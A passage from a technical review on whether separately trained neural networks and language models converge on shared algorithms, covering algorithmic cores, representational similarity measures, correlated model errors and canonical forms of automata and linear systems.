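which trace the surface of a ring doughnut, or torus. Adding the first number to the third and the second to the fourth turns the torus into the disc, so Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues count both as versions of one solution. But the torus network still has the two inputs separately, like the late adder, whereas the disc network has already combined them.

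### Finding what several training runs share

In *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, Schiffman (2026) looks for an *algorithmic core*, a small subspace of the hidden states that is necessary and sufficient for a task and recurs across training runs. Researchers who analyze networks by hand usually have to start with a guess about the algorithm, but this method doesn't require one.

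The method searches for directions in the hidden space that both vary between inputs and affect the output. Suppose a hidden state has three numbers. The first varies a lot, but later layers don't use it. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is the same for every input. The third varies and affects the output, so only the third belongs in the core.

For a real model, Schiffman records the hidden states in a table $H$, with one row per input. A second table, $J$, holds the sensitivity of each task-related output to each number in the hidden state. A standard procedure called singular value decomposition then splits their product into patterns and ranks them by strength:

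$$HJ^{\top}=U\Sigma V^{\top}.$$

Translating the $r$ strongest patterns in $U$ back into directions in the hidden space gives a candidate core. The matrix $P$ keeps only the part of a hidden state $h$ that lies within those directions. Schiffman tests the candidate with two ablations. The core is sufficient if the model still does the task when $Ph$ replaces $h$, and necessary if performance falls to about chance when $h-Ph$ replaces $h$.

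The simplest task used sequences of four symbols. Each symbol was repeated with a probability of 75 percent and otherwise followed by the next one in a fixed cycle. Schiffman trained three small transformers from different random starts, and each predicted the next symbol correctly 74.8 percent of the time, close to the best possible 75 percent.

Each model's hidden state had 64 numbers, but its core had only three dimensions. Keeping just the core left accuracy at 74.8 percent, and removing it reduced accuracy to 24–26 percent, about chance. The three cores pointed in almost unrelated directions, with overlaps of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale where 1 means the same subspace. Yet canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which can rotate and stretch one core to match another, gave correlations of 0.999, 0.999 and 0.93 to 0.96 for the three dimensions.

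Some of that agreement would appear by chance. In a control with 12 models, random three-dimensional subspaces had average correlations of 0.89 and 0.65 in the first two dimensions. In the third, the average was 0.16, compared with 0.95 for the cores, so only the third correlation shows that the cores are alike.

For each core, Schiffman also fitted a matrix that predicts the core's state from its state one step earlier, and compared the matrix's *eigenvalues* with those of the process that generated the symbols. An eigenvalue describes how a pattern shrinks, grows or rotates from step to step. In this process, if the first and third symbols are each five percentage points more likely than usual and the other two five points less likely, these differences halve at the next step, so the eigenvalue for that pattern is 0.5. The corresponding eigenvalues for the three cores were 0.48, 0.49 and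 0.51. The other two eigenvalues, $0.75\pm0.25i$, matched to two decimal places.

The match is weaker evidence of a shared algorithm than it seems, because a lookup table with four entries would have passed the same test. The best prediction depends only on the current symbol, so a network only has to represent which of the four symbols is current. Four points that don't all lie in one plane span three dimensions, and the sequence determines how the state moves between them, which also fixes the eigenvalues.

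### Modular addition again

Schiffman next trained three transformers on addition with a modulus of 53. These networks *grokked*, which means they memorised the training examples first and learned to answer new ones only much later, after about 800 passes through the data. Before that point, a matrix fitted to the effect of adding 1 had eigenvalues of many sizes. Afterwards, many of them had size 1, which is what pure rotation produces. The fitting procedure did not assume rotation, so the result supports the account that Nanda and colleagues reached by hand.

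All three networks used rotation, but with different frequencies. Each used more than one frequency, although one is enough to give the right answer.

With further training, the cores grew from about 15 dimensions to about 50. The cause seems to be *weight decay*, which shrinks the weights slightly at every training step. When Schiffman switched it off after grokking, the cores stayed compact. The growth may seem odd, since people generally expect weight decay to simplify a network.

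The seven-hour clock shows how keeping weights small can lead to a larger core. Frequency 1 alone would need a strength of about 4.25 to reach a margin of 1.60, while frequencies 1 and 3 together reach it with a strength of 1 each. Weight decay acts like a penalty on the squares of the weights. The squared strengths add up to about 18 with frequency 1 alone and 2 with both frequencies, so weight decay favours using many frequencies, each at low strength. The networks with continued weight decay approached the maximum of 26.

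In this case, pressure towards simple solutions made the cores less compact, although one intuition behind the strong hypothesis is that such pressure would lead every run to the same compact core. The pressure may still have made the runs more alike, because networks that all use every frequency do not differ in which ones they use.

Most of the growth was duplication. After 2,000 passes, ten dimensions were enough to do the task, but removing the ability required deleting 18. The size of a core therefore depends on whether one counts only the dimensions needed for the task or also the duplicates.

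### Cores in language models

The other two tasks used six existing language models: three sizes of GPT-2, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 32B. In the first, a model had to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The key to the cabinets is", where the verb must match "key" rather than the nearer noun, "cabinets". Schiffman scored each model by the chance that it favoured plural verbs more after a plural subject than after a singular one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

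In all six models, the core was a single direction in a late layer:

| Intervention | Lowest score of the six models | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.93 |
| Keep only the core | 0.92 | 0.997 |
| Remove the core | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| Flip the core | 0.02 | 0.09 |

Flipping the core direction reverses the hidden state along it, so a strongly singular state becomes strongly plural. In one model, flipping it after "The key next to the cabinets" lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised the probability of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. When Schiffman flipped the direction throughout longer passages, the models also confused "has" and "have", which were not used to find the direction.

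Removing the core lowered the models' scores to well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, probably because the trap noun always had the opposite number from the subject and the models matched the verb to it once they could no longer identify the subject.

To compare models, Schiffman measured how far along the core direction each prompt fell in each model. These positions correlated at 0.92 to 0.97 within the GPT-2 family and 0.62 to 0.94 across families. The correlations stayed positive after Schiffman controlled for whether each noun was singular or plural, so the models also partly matched in which prompts were more strongly singular or plural.

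This is good evidence that the models represent grammatical number in similar ways, but weak evidence about how they find the subject. The core was in the final layer in Gemma 2 and the largest GPT-2, and close to the end in the others. By then the models may have mostly finished finding the subject, and the direction may mainly encode the result. Two models could take different steps to identify "key" as the subject and still encode the answer in the same way.

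The last task comes closer to showing the steps. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary", which requires it to detect that "John" appears twice and output the other name. A core at the end of the sentence was sufficient but not necessary, since the models usually answered correctly without it. Schiffman therefore looked for a pair of cores, one at the second "John" and one at the end.

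The pairs took up 16 to 143 dimensions in total, less than 5 percent of the hidden space. On new sentences with new names, the models scored above 0.99 with only the two cores and 0.53 to 0.69 without them. Flipping either core alone reversed the answer.

Schiffman then fitted a matrix $A$ that predicts the state of the second core from the state of the first. To test it, Schiffman took the first core's state from a sentence in which Mary was the repeated name, inserted it into the sentence about John, and measured how the second core changed. A model's own matrix explained 77 percent of this change on average. A matrix translated from another model explained 60 percent, but about zero when the translation was based on mismatched sentences.

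The borrowed matrix works only when fitted linear maps translate between the two models' cores. The result therefore shows that different models pass similar information from the repeated name to the end of the sentence, up to a change of coordinates. It doesn't compare the many layers in between. Earlier researchers traced the task in GPT-2 Small to 26 attention heads, but the result doesn't show that Qwen has heads with the same roles.

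### Where the task leaves a choice

The way language models represent numbers shows more directly when training runs converge. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied embeddings, the lists of values that models assign to tokens before the first layer. In every language model they examined, the embeddings of the tokens for 0 to 999 had patterns that repeat every two, five and ten numbers.

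Even a plain count of how often each number occurs in text has these patterns, perhaps because people write round numbers more often, so the patterns don't by themselves show that a model has learned about last digits. To test whether the embeddings contain anything more, Fu and colleagues trained models of about 300 million parameters on the same text and used linear probes to predict each number's last digit. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the probe scored 85 for a transformer and 78 for a newer kind of recurrent network. It scored near 0 for an LSTM, an older recurrent design, although the LSTM had the stronger repeating pattern.

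Suppose, for example, that a model places every number from 0 to 99 on a line at the sum of its two digits. Numbers that end in 8 are on average one unit further along than those that end in 7, so the pattern repeats every ten numbers. But 8, 17, 26 and 35 all sit at the same point, so no probe could recover their last digits from it. Fu and colleagues prove that a repeating pattern is necessary but not sufficient for such a probe to succeed.

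The training data mattered as well as the LSTM's design. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number in a transformer's training text with a random one, keeping the overall frequencies the same, the repeating patterns remained but the probe's accuracy fell to chance. An LSTM could learn the digits after they added connections that let information skip layers, which transformers also have.

They then trained transformers only on addition, and the results depended heavily on how the task split up the numbers. In sums with up to nine digits, each token holds three digits, so the model has to add each group of three and keep only the remainder after division by 1,000. All the runs learned nearly perfect representations of remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10. In sums that fit into one token, the model never has to take this remainder, and the representations depended on the random starting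 weights and on the *optimizer*, the procedure that adjusts them. With one optimizer, only one of the two runs learned to answer new sums.

Each optimizer had only two runs, but the contrast suggests why some studies find convergence and others don't. Separate runs are likely to share a structure if the task requires it, but if the task allows several, the random start may determine which one each run learns. *Probing the effect of data representation on transformer learning* (Scullen, Kvinge and Jenne, 2026) also found that convergence depends on the task. The study gave transformers the same rearranged lists in different formats. Models that had to find the length of the longest increasing sequence of entries, not necessarily adjacent, converged on similar internal computations whatever the format, but this didn't happen on every task.

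### Several algorithms in one network

Asking whether two networks use the same algorithm assumes that researchers can identify the algorithm each one uses. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* on networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

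There are several ways to build XOR from simpler logical operations. One is to check that at least one input is true, but not both. Another is to check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first. Méloux and colleagues wanted to know which of these the network used.

One study found 85 *circuits*, or parts of the network, that could each compute XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit had 536 consistent interpretations on average, making about 45,500 in total. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps when the researchers intervened on them. Both algorithms matched the network perfectly, and there were 159 different ways to match them in total.

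A single neuron shows how one network can have so many interpretations. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs, each 0 or 1, so its value is 0, 1 or 2. It computes "or" if we count any value above 0.5 as true, but "and" if we count only values above 1.5. Both readings describe the neuron correctly, and each leads to a different explanation of the neurons that follow.

The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number, up to about four operations. This fits one of Huh and colleagues' explanations for convergence, that fewer solutions work as the number of tasks grows. But no network had exactly one interpretation, and choosing the simplest did not narrow them to one either.

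Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models may behave differently from toy networks, and that having many interpretations of a model need not be a problem for someone who only wants to predict or control it. But the ambiguity matters for a claim about convergence. If thousands of descriptions fit one network, two networks could easily have one in common, and a researcher who looks for a match may find one. Schiffman proposes looking for properties that stay the same across training runs instead of comparing circuits, though someone still has to decide which properties count.

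### How closely to describe an algorithm

Modular addition illustrates how much the verdict depends on the level of description:

| Description of the method | Do separately trained networks share it? |
|---|---|
| Gives the right sum | Yes, if training succeeds |
| Combines frequencies to single out the answer | Usually |
| Combines the inputs in the first layer (disc) or keeps them apart (torus) | Depends on the design |
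| Uses a particular set of frequencies | Usually not |
| Uses particular neurons and weights | No |

The digit-by-digit and doubling methods of multiplying 13 by 24 count as the same algorithm if it is described as "split one number, multiply by the parts and add", but not if the description specifies how to split the number.

A coarse description can still be tested. The account by McCracken and colleagues rules out a network that memorises every sum, and it predicts how the number of frequencies should grow with the modulus. Convergence at that level is a finding because it could have been false. But researchers can always make two methods match by describing them more vaguely, so they should fix the level of description before comparing them. Researchers could class the clock and the pizza as one algorithm partly because they had new measurements of the networks and partly because they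 used a broader definition.

These tasks are also much simpler than general reasoning. Addition modulo 53 has only 2,809 ordered pairs of inputs, and a network trained only on that task has no other skills to interfere. The problem about Mary and John comes closest to reasoning in the sense used here, because the model has to derive the answer from the sentence by steps that also work for other names. But the sentences all have nearly the same structure, and the model only has to choose between two names.

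The strong hypothesis also requires one core that serves many kinds of problem. Schiffman's method extracts a core for one precisely defined task at a time. The agreement core was usually in a later layer than either core for names. Six models may therefore share a way of choosing verbs and a way of choosing names without using a general method of reasoning for both.

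## Whether language models that represent alike also reason alike

Choosing a verb or a name is a narrow task, so Schiffman could test what six language models do with the information they extract. For word problems and science questions, researchers have to rely on less direct evidence. They check whether models have similar hidden states on problems they solve, whether one model can use another's hidden states, and whether models make the same mistakes.

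### Most alike on the problems they fail

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 16 language models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used 800 problems, 200 from each of four tests: GSM8K for school mathematics, ARC-Challenge for science, TruthfulQA for common misconceptions, and HellaSwag, which asks how an everyday scene continues. Most of the results come from 14 of the models, which form 91 pairs.

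The 14 models had more similar hidden states on hard problems, which at most four of them solved, than on easy ones, which at least ten solved. CKA averaged 0.897 on hard problems and 0.830 on easy ones, and mutual nearest neighbours showed the same pattern. If similar hidden states came from a shared way of reasoning, one would expect the models to be most alike on the problems they solve. The two largest models also were more alike on hard problems, and the difference was larger among four models without instruction training, at 0.962 and 0.827.

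The pattern varied between tests:

| Test | CKA on hard problems minus CKA on easy ones |
|---|---|
| Science | +0.110 |
| Common misconceptions | +0.084 |
| Everyday scenes | +0.007 |
| Mathematics | −0.122 |

Mathematics was the exception, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones.

Usama and Chang suggest that when a problem is too hard for a model, its attention spreads over the whole text instead of settling on the words that matter. They measured this spread by entropy. If an attention head gives weight $a_i$ to position $i$, the entropy is

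$$H=-\sum_i a_i\log a_i.$$

The entropy of a head's attention weights is higher when the head spreads its attention more evenly. Equal weights on four words give an entropy of 1.39, while a weight of 0.97 on one word and 0.01 on each of the others gives 0.17. A head with evenly spread attention computes something close to an average of the input, and such averages might look similar in different models. In the six models checked, entropy was higher on problems that fewer models solved. But a longer problem also gives a head more positions to spread its attention over, so length could explain the correlation.

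Usama and Chang suggest that mathematics is an exception because arithmetic has few correct algorithms, so models that succeed have to use similar ones. This is one of the intuitions behind the strong hypothesis, and the mathematics result is the study's most encouraging one for that hypothesis. However, they proposed this explanation after seeing the exception, and they say it needs independent testing. If it is right, formal logic should behave like mathematics.

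The timing of the measurements also counts against this explanation. Usama and Chang recorded each hidden state at the last token of the input, before the model had written anything. A model that works through a GSM8K problem in writing has done little of the arithmetic by then, so the similarity can hardly come from how models carry digits.

Chance levels may also explain some of the pattern. CKA tends to be higher when there are fewer inputs, and Usama and Chang report no calibration like that of Gröger and colleagues. This hardly matters for all tests together, because the hard group has 201 problems and the easy group 224. That difference could change the chance level by at most about 0.03 if the effective dimension is the same in both groups.

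The results for single tests are more vulnerable to bias from group size. Suppose the models found 120 of the 200 science questions easy and 40 hard. With an effective dimension of 50, the chance level would be 0.29 for the easy questions and 0.56 for the hard ones. If mathematics had many hard problems and few easy ones, the chance level would be higher for the easy ones. The paper gives group sizes only for the four tests combined, so group size might explain part of the pattern in science and part of the exception in mathematics.

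Across all 800 problems, CKA, a measure of representational similarity, averaged 0.864 between networks with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones. Usama and Chang conclude that much of the similarity comes from the transformer design, and that training makes models less alike.

*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* reports the same reversal for one pair of models, with a CKA of about 0.01 after training and 0.8 before. But their mutual nearest-neighbour scores were higher after training, at 0.18 to 0.30 compared with 0.05 to 0.06 before. A few neurons with very large values may dominate CKA in trained models. In Usama and Chang's data, however, the untrained networks also scored higher on nearest neighbours, so it is unclear whether training makes models less similar. A CKA of 0.83 or 0.90 is poor evidence that two models have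 learned the same thing if untrained networks can reach 0.86.

### Before and after the decision

Usama and Chang also divided each model's layers into two stages, before and after the model's decision. To locate the decision, they trained probes to predict from the hidden states whether the model would answer correctly, and chose the first layer where a probe beat chance. CKA averaged 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it, and the gap exceeded 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs. They conclude that models encode a problem in similar ways but differ in how they produce an answer.

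This is the study's most direct evidence that models with similar representations can reason differently, but it is hard to reconcile with another of its results. When Usama and Chang compared models by depth, CKA was 0.944 in the middle layers and 0.917 in the deep ones. Deep layers should mostly come after the decision, yet their score is more than three times the post-decision average. The appendices don't resolve the discrepancy.

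It is also doubtful that the dividing layer marks a decision. A probe might predict success because the hidden state reflects how difficult the problem is, before the model has reached an answer. The states also come from the last input token, where the later layers help produce the first word of the reply. The low score could therefore partly reflect different opening words, such as "Let's" and "First", even if the models then take identical steps.

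With step-by-step prompting, the gap shrank from 0.60 to 0.52. A better test would compare hidden states at matching points in the written solutions, such as just after both models compute the same intermediate total.

### Predicting success without affecting it

To test whether models share information about their own success, Usama and Chang trained a probe on one model's hidden states, then applied it to another's to predict whether that second model would answer correctly. The predictions were right 66 percent of the time, only about three points better than the 62.9 percent achieved by always guessing the more common outcome. The models' hidden states differ in width, and the paper doesn't describe how a probe for one width was made to fit another.

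They then removed the directions that the probes relied on and counted how many answers changed. In their first test, which used the five problems that all 14 models had solved, 1.5 percent of the 70 answers changed, or about one answer. On a larger set of problems that at least ten models had solved, an average of 5.5 percent of answers changed across eight models.

Usama and Chang call the shared information *epiphenomenal*, meaning it accompanies the computation but has almost no effect on it. That may be true of information about success, but the models may still use the rest of what they share. A student's feeling that an exam question is hard may predict a wrong answer without affecting how the student solves it. Similarly, the ablation removed a sign of success and may have left intact the quantities and relations that a model needs to succeed. The study also reports no comparison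 with random directions, and Jiang's experiments showed that a hidden state may hold a second copy of what an ablation removes.

### Similar states with different functions

Even without these experiments, there is reason to think that similar hidden states need not mean similar computation. Braun and colleagues proved this for two-layer linear networks. They also simulated a common test of similarity, in which a researcher tries to predict one network's hidden states from another's. The success of these predictions depended mainly on whether the hidden states carried information irrelevant to the task, and only slightly on whether the networks computed the same function.

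Nonlinear networks can also give the same answers with different hidden states. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden neurons to recognise handwritten digits, then adjusted its weights until its hidden states for 1,024 images together formed a picture of two elephants. The network still gave every training image the same label as before.

A small example shows how a high CKA can hide a difference in the part that matters. Suppose two networks each have two hidden neurons. In both, the first neuron has the value $10z$, where $z$ is 1 for a long prompt and −1 for a short one, and the output ignores it. The second neuron computes $x_1+x_2$ in one network and $x_1-x_2$ in the other, and the output copies it. If $z$, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and each is equally likely to be 1 or −1, the first neuron has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 2. The two second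 neurons are uncorrelated, so

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{100^2}{100^2+2^2}\approx0.9996.$$

One network adds and the other subtracts, but CKA reflects almost nothing except the length of the prompt.

Moving hidden states between models, as Zhou and colleagues did, is a stricter test. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, first posted in August 2026, a small network learned to translate hidden states from the middle of one language model into those of another. For three pairs of models with the usual design, the translated state for a new question was closest to the receiving model's own state for that question 45 to 50 percent of the time, against 5 percent by chance. The score was no better than chance when the receiving model was FLAN-T5, which reads text in both directions.

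The translated state was then inserted into the receiving model while it wrote a reply. A transfer counted as a success if the reply resembled the original question more than any of 19 others. Transfers from Qwen2 to Phi-3 succeeded in 7 of 30 trials, compared with none when the inserted state came from the wrong question. The two transfers into Mistral-7B never succeeded, although Mistral's states had been as easy to match as Phi-3's.

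Even the successful replies usually didn't answer the question. A state from "What is the square of 9?" led to text about the area of a triangle, and one from a question about the wheels on a bicycle led to text about animals' legs. These transfers carried over something like a topic, not a method of finding the answer. The failures with Mistral don't show that it reasons differently either, since inserting a state at one layer could fail for technical reasons.

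### The same wrong answers

Two models that both answer a question correctly will give the same answer even if they reason differently. Their mistakes are better evidence of whether they reason alike, because there are usually several possible wrong answers.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both are wrong. Among 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions, this happened 60 percent of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a set with more options per question, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent at random. More accurate models agreed more on their mistakes, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared developers and basic designs.

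Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because wrong options are rarely equally tempting. Suppose models that get a question wrong choose its three wrong options with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Two such models choosing independently would agree $0.7^2+0.2^2+0.1^2=54$ percent of the time. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that were wrong chose the same option 87 percent of the time. Their shared mistakes may be due as much to how people write exam questions as to how models reason.

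Questions without answer options avoid this problem. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.591 between different models' errors in rough numerical estimates. With that correlation, one estimate from each of 30 models gives about as much information as 1.65 independent estimates. Errors were not clearly more similar between models from the same family than between models from different families. Similar training text, peculiar questions or mistakes in the answer key could each produce this correlation.

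*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. However, good forecasters make similar errors when something unlikely happens. If an event with an 80 percent chance doesn't happen, everyone who correctly estimated its chance is off by 0.8 in the same direction.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a score that corrects for accuracy. If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models agree and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often independent models with the same accuracy would agree, the score is

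$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

For two models that each answer 80 percent of four-option questions correctly, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is $0.8^2+0.2^2/3$, or about 0.65. If they agree on 75 percent of the questions, $\kappa$ is 0.28. The full version uses the probabilities the models give to each option instead of only their top choices.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. The similarity score rose with accuracy on both tests they used. Convergence could explain this trend, but so could mistakes in the answer key. Suppose a test of 100 questions has five wrong answers in its key. Two models that answered every question correctly would be marked wrong on the same five questions, with the same answers, and their similarity score would be 1. As models improve,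 errors in the key account for a larger share of their apparent mistakes. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the trend, but faulty keys still could.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found some agreement between GPT-4.1's and Claude's confident mistakes on difficult science questions. On one question, every model chose D although the answer key listed B, which could be an error.

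Some patterns in models' mistakes have little to do with knowledge or reasoning. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letter instead of the question. It also depended heavily on one small model, and little structure remained without it.

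Two models can make the same mistake using different algorithms. For example, both might rank 9.11 above 9.9. One might compare 11 with 9 as whole numbers, while the other treats 9.11 and 9.9 as software versions, where 9.11 does come later.

### Similar writing and similar reasoning traces

A model's style may help to predict which mistakes it shares with others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared the text that 38 models wrote in response to 100 open-ended prompts. If $C(x)$ is the length of a text after compression and $xy$ is two texts joined together, their distance is

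$$\frac{C(xy)-\min\{C(x),C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x),C(y)\}}.$$

Two texts that compress to 100 and 120 bytes separately and 150 bytes together have a distance of 0.42. If they had nothing in common, they would compress to 220 bytes together and the distance would be 1. Tieman and Markou then removed the part of the distance that depends only on which characters the texts contain.

Pairs of models that wrote less alike shared fewer mistakes on ten other tests. The link was weak, with an average rank correlation of −0.216 after controlling for meaning and ability, but it was negative on every test. Tieman and Markou used the other models' mistakes to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was, which is a better baseline than random choice. They don't claim to have recovered the models' internal computation. Shared training text could make two models both write alike and make similar mistakes.

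Reasoning models give researchers more to compare because they write out a long *reasoning trace* before they answer. Developers can train a smaller model on a larger model's traces, a form of *distillation*. *Cognitive Flow* (Matos, Silva and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2025) used 748 mathematics problems at three levels to compare DeepSeek-R1 with three smaller models distilled from it and with QwQ-32B, which was not distilled from it.

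Another language model labelled each step of a trace, for example as breaking down the problem, calculating or concluding. Matos and colleagues then counted how often one kind of step followed another. If a model moves on from calculating ten times, and six of those moves are to concluding, that transition has a probability of 0.6. The full table of transitions describes the model's style of reasoning.

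Researchers found that distilling a larger model into smaller ones can reproduce its style under some conditions, but that the smaller models diverged from it on simpler problems. Similar reasoning traces can therefore result from copying, though copying doesn't always produce them. Traces are also imperfect evidence of the algorithm a model uses, because the steps it writes may not be the ones that led to its answer.

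### How independent the models are

Few pairs of well-known language models are independent in the sense the strong hypothesis requires. Most are transformers, and many were trained on the same web pages, books and encyclopedia articles. Some were trained on another model's output, and others share weights. Kim and colleagues found two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, that gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public statement that the models were related.

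The strong hypothesis requires models to arrive at the same reasoning independently. If they all learned it from one source, that source would explain the similarity, and models that learned from a different source might reason differently.

In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of small networks of the same design and varied the share of training examples each pair had in common from none to all. In most cases, the similarity of the two networks' representations, measured by CKA, rose steadily with the overlap, for both text and images.

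They also varied the task without changing the data. Each picture showed a coloured shape and a digit. One network might learn to name the shape and the other the digit, or both might learn to name shape, digit and colour. The more the tasks overlapped, the more similar the networks became, which supports Huh and colleagues' idea that shared tasks lead to shared representations.

Li and colleagues used *mutual information* to measure how well each kind of overlap predicted CKA. It is zero when knowing one quantity doesn't help predict the other. It was 0.360 for shared data, 0.566 for shared tasks and 0.747 when both varied together. The experiments used different datasets, so these figures don't show that tasks matter more than data in general. Networks with no examples in common also learned from the same kind of material, such as different halves of one collection of children's stories.

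The same approach could separate inheritance from convergence in reasoning. Researchers would train several groups of models from scratch, with equal amounts of text and similar final accuracy, and change one source of similarity at a time:

| Pair of models | Similarity if it is mostly inherited | Similarity if reasoning converges |
|---|---|---|
| Same text and design, different random starts | High | High |
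| Text from separate sources, same design | Lower | High |
| Text from separate sources, different designs | Lower still | High |
| As in the row above, but both also learn from one model's traces | High again | About the same |

The test problems should use invented names, such as Bo the dax and Mip the wug, so that models can't give the same answers just because they learned the same facts. Besides comparing the models' hidden states and mistakes, researchers would need to change an intermediate result inside each model, such as which of two objects is heavier, and check whether the same later steps change.

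Training models on separate sources of text would still not make them fully independent, since people wrote all the text and most people learned similar methods at school. Two models could both learn column addition from human examples, even if they might not have discovered it on their own. A stricter test would train models on generated problems and final answers, with no worked solutions. The networks that learned modular addition met this condition, because their training data contained only sums and answers, with no examples of the rotation method.

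## What a canonical form is, and when one exists

Even if experiments of this kind showed that separately trained models reason alike, the strong hypothesis would still require a standard way to write down what they share. Mathematicians and computer scientists have looked for standard forms of machines, formulas, programs and proofs. They found some and proved that others are impossible to compute. Their results give some idea of what to expect for reasoning.

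### Deciding what counts as the same

A canonical form depends on an *equivalence relation*, a rule for when two objects count as the same. Every object must be equivalent to itself. If $x$ is equivalent to $y$, then $y$ must be equivalent to $x$, and if $y$ is also equivalent to $z$, then $x$ must be equivalent to $z$. Such a rule sorts the objects into groups, and the canonical form represents a whole group, as 1/2 represents 2/4, 3/6 and every other fraction equal to it.

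The condition about chains causes a problem when we compare trained models. Suppose two models count as equivalent if they disagree on at most 1 percent of questions. Model A could be equivalent to B, and B to C, while A and C disagree on 2 percent. A and B would then need the same form, as would B and C, but A and C would need different forms, so no canonical form can exist under this definition. Separate training runs only ever produce models that are approximately alike, so we would first have to choose some exact property for them to share.

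For any kind of object, we can ask whether a canonical form exists, whether it is unique, and whether anyone can compute it. Existence alone means little, because if people can write the objects down, they can always choose the shortest description in each group and break ties alphabetically. Uniqueness is more informative, because it means that a natural standard, such as being as small as possible, picks out one member of each group without an arbitrary tie-break.

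### Machines with a few states

The best example of a canonical form comes from the *finite automaton*, a simple machine that reads a string one symbol at a time. The machine has a fixed number of states, and each symbol it reads moves it from its current state to the next. It accepts the string if it ends in an accepting state.

The machine below accepts strings of 0s and 1s that contain an even number of 1s. It starts in state A and counts the 1s modulo 4.

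| State | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 | Accepts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | B | Yes |
| B | B | C | No |
| C | C | D | Yes |
| D | D | A | No |

Four states are more than the task needs. To reduce the machine, we group the accepting states A and C, group the rejecting states B and D, and check whether any symbol sends two members of a group to different groups. A 0 leaves every state where it is. A 1 sends A and C to B and D, both rejecting, and sends B and D to C and A, both accepting. Members of the same group therefore give the same answer for any later input, so we can merge them. The result has two states, "even so far" and "odd so far". A 1 switches between them and a 0 does nothing.

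Every correct machine for this task reduces to the same two states, however large it is. To see this, we first delete the states that no string can reach. If two strings lead to the same state, the machine gives the same answer for both, so both must have an even number of 1s or both an odd number. We can therefore label every remaining state "even" or "odd". A 1 always leads to a state with the other label, and a 0 to a state with the same label. Merging the states with the same label gives the two-state machine.

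John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved the general version in 1957. Two strings count as equivalent if no continuation would make one acceptable and the other not. If this sorts the strings into a finite number of groups, the smallest machine has that many states and is unique apart from the names of its states. This machine is the canonical form, and fast methods can find it. Two independently built machines for the same task therefore reduce to the same machine once their redundancy is removed.

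Uniqueness depends on the kind of machine, though. A *nondeterministic* automaton may have several possible next states, and accepts a string if at least one path ends in an accepting state. Suppose the only symbol is 1, and the machine should accept any string with at least one symbol. One solution moves to the accepting state at the first 1 and stays there. Another can stay in the starting state for any number of 1s, then move to the accepting state at the last 1. Both have two states, the fewest possible, but they are different machines. Finding a smallest nondeterministic machine is also much harder, in general, than finding a smallest deterministic one.

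In principle, the theorem applies to a bounded reasoner, because any device with a fixed amount of memory has a finite number of states, so a smallest equivalent machine exists. But a memory of 1,000 bits has about $10^{301}$ states, and even after merging equivalent states there could be too many to write down. The smallest machine would also depend on everything the device does. Two models that reasoned identically would still reduce to different machines if only one could name the capital of Peru.

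### Systems with numbers for states

The state of a *linear system* is a list of numbers $h$. At each step, the system combines its state with an input $u$ and produces an output $y$:

$$h_{t+1}=Ah_t+Bu_t,\qquad y_t=Ch_t.$$

In the 1960s the engineer Rudolf Kalman showed how to reduce such a system, by removing every part of the state that the inputs never reach or that never affects the output. If two systems start from zero and always give the same outputs for the same inputs, their reduced versions have equally many dimensions and differ only by a change of coordinates. Some invertible matrix $T$ turns one into the other:

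$$A'=TAT^{-1},\qquad B'=TB,\qquad C'=CT^{-1}.$$

For example, suppose a system's state is a single number, with $A=0.5$, $B=1$ and $C=1$. If it receives the input 4 and then nothing, its state and output are both 4, 2 and 1 over the next three steps. A second system has $A=0.5$, $B=2$ and $C=0.5$. For the same input, its state is 8, 4 and 2, but its output is still 4, 2 and 1. To get a canonical form, we only need a convention for the coordinates, such as scaling the state so that $B=1$.

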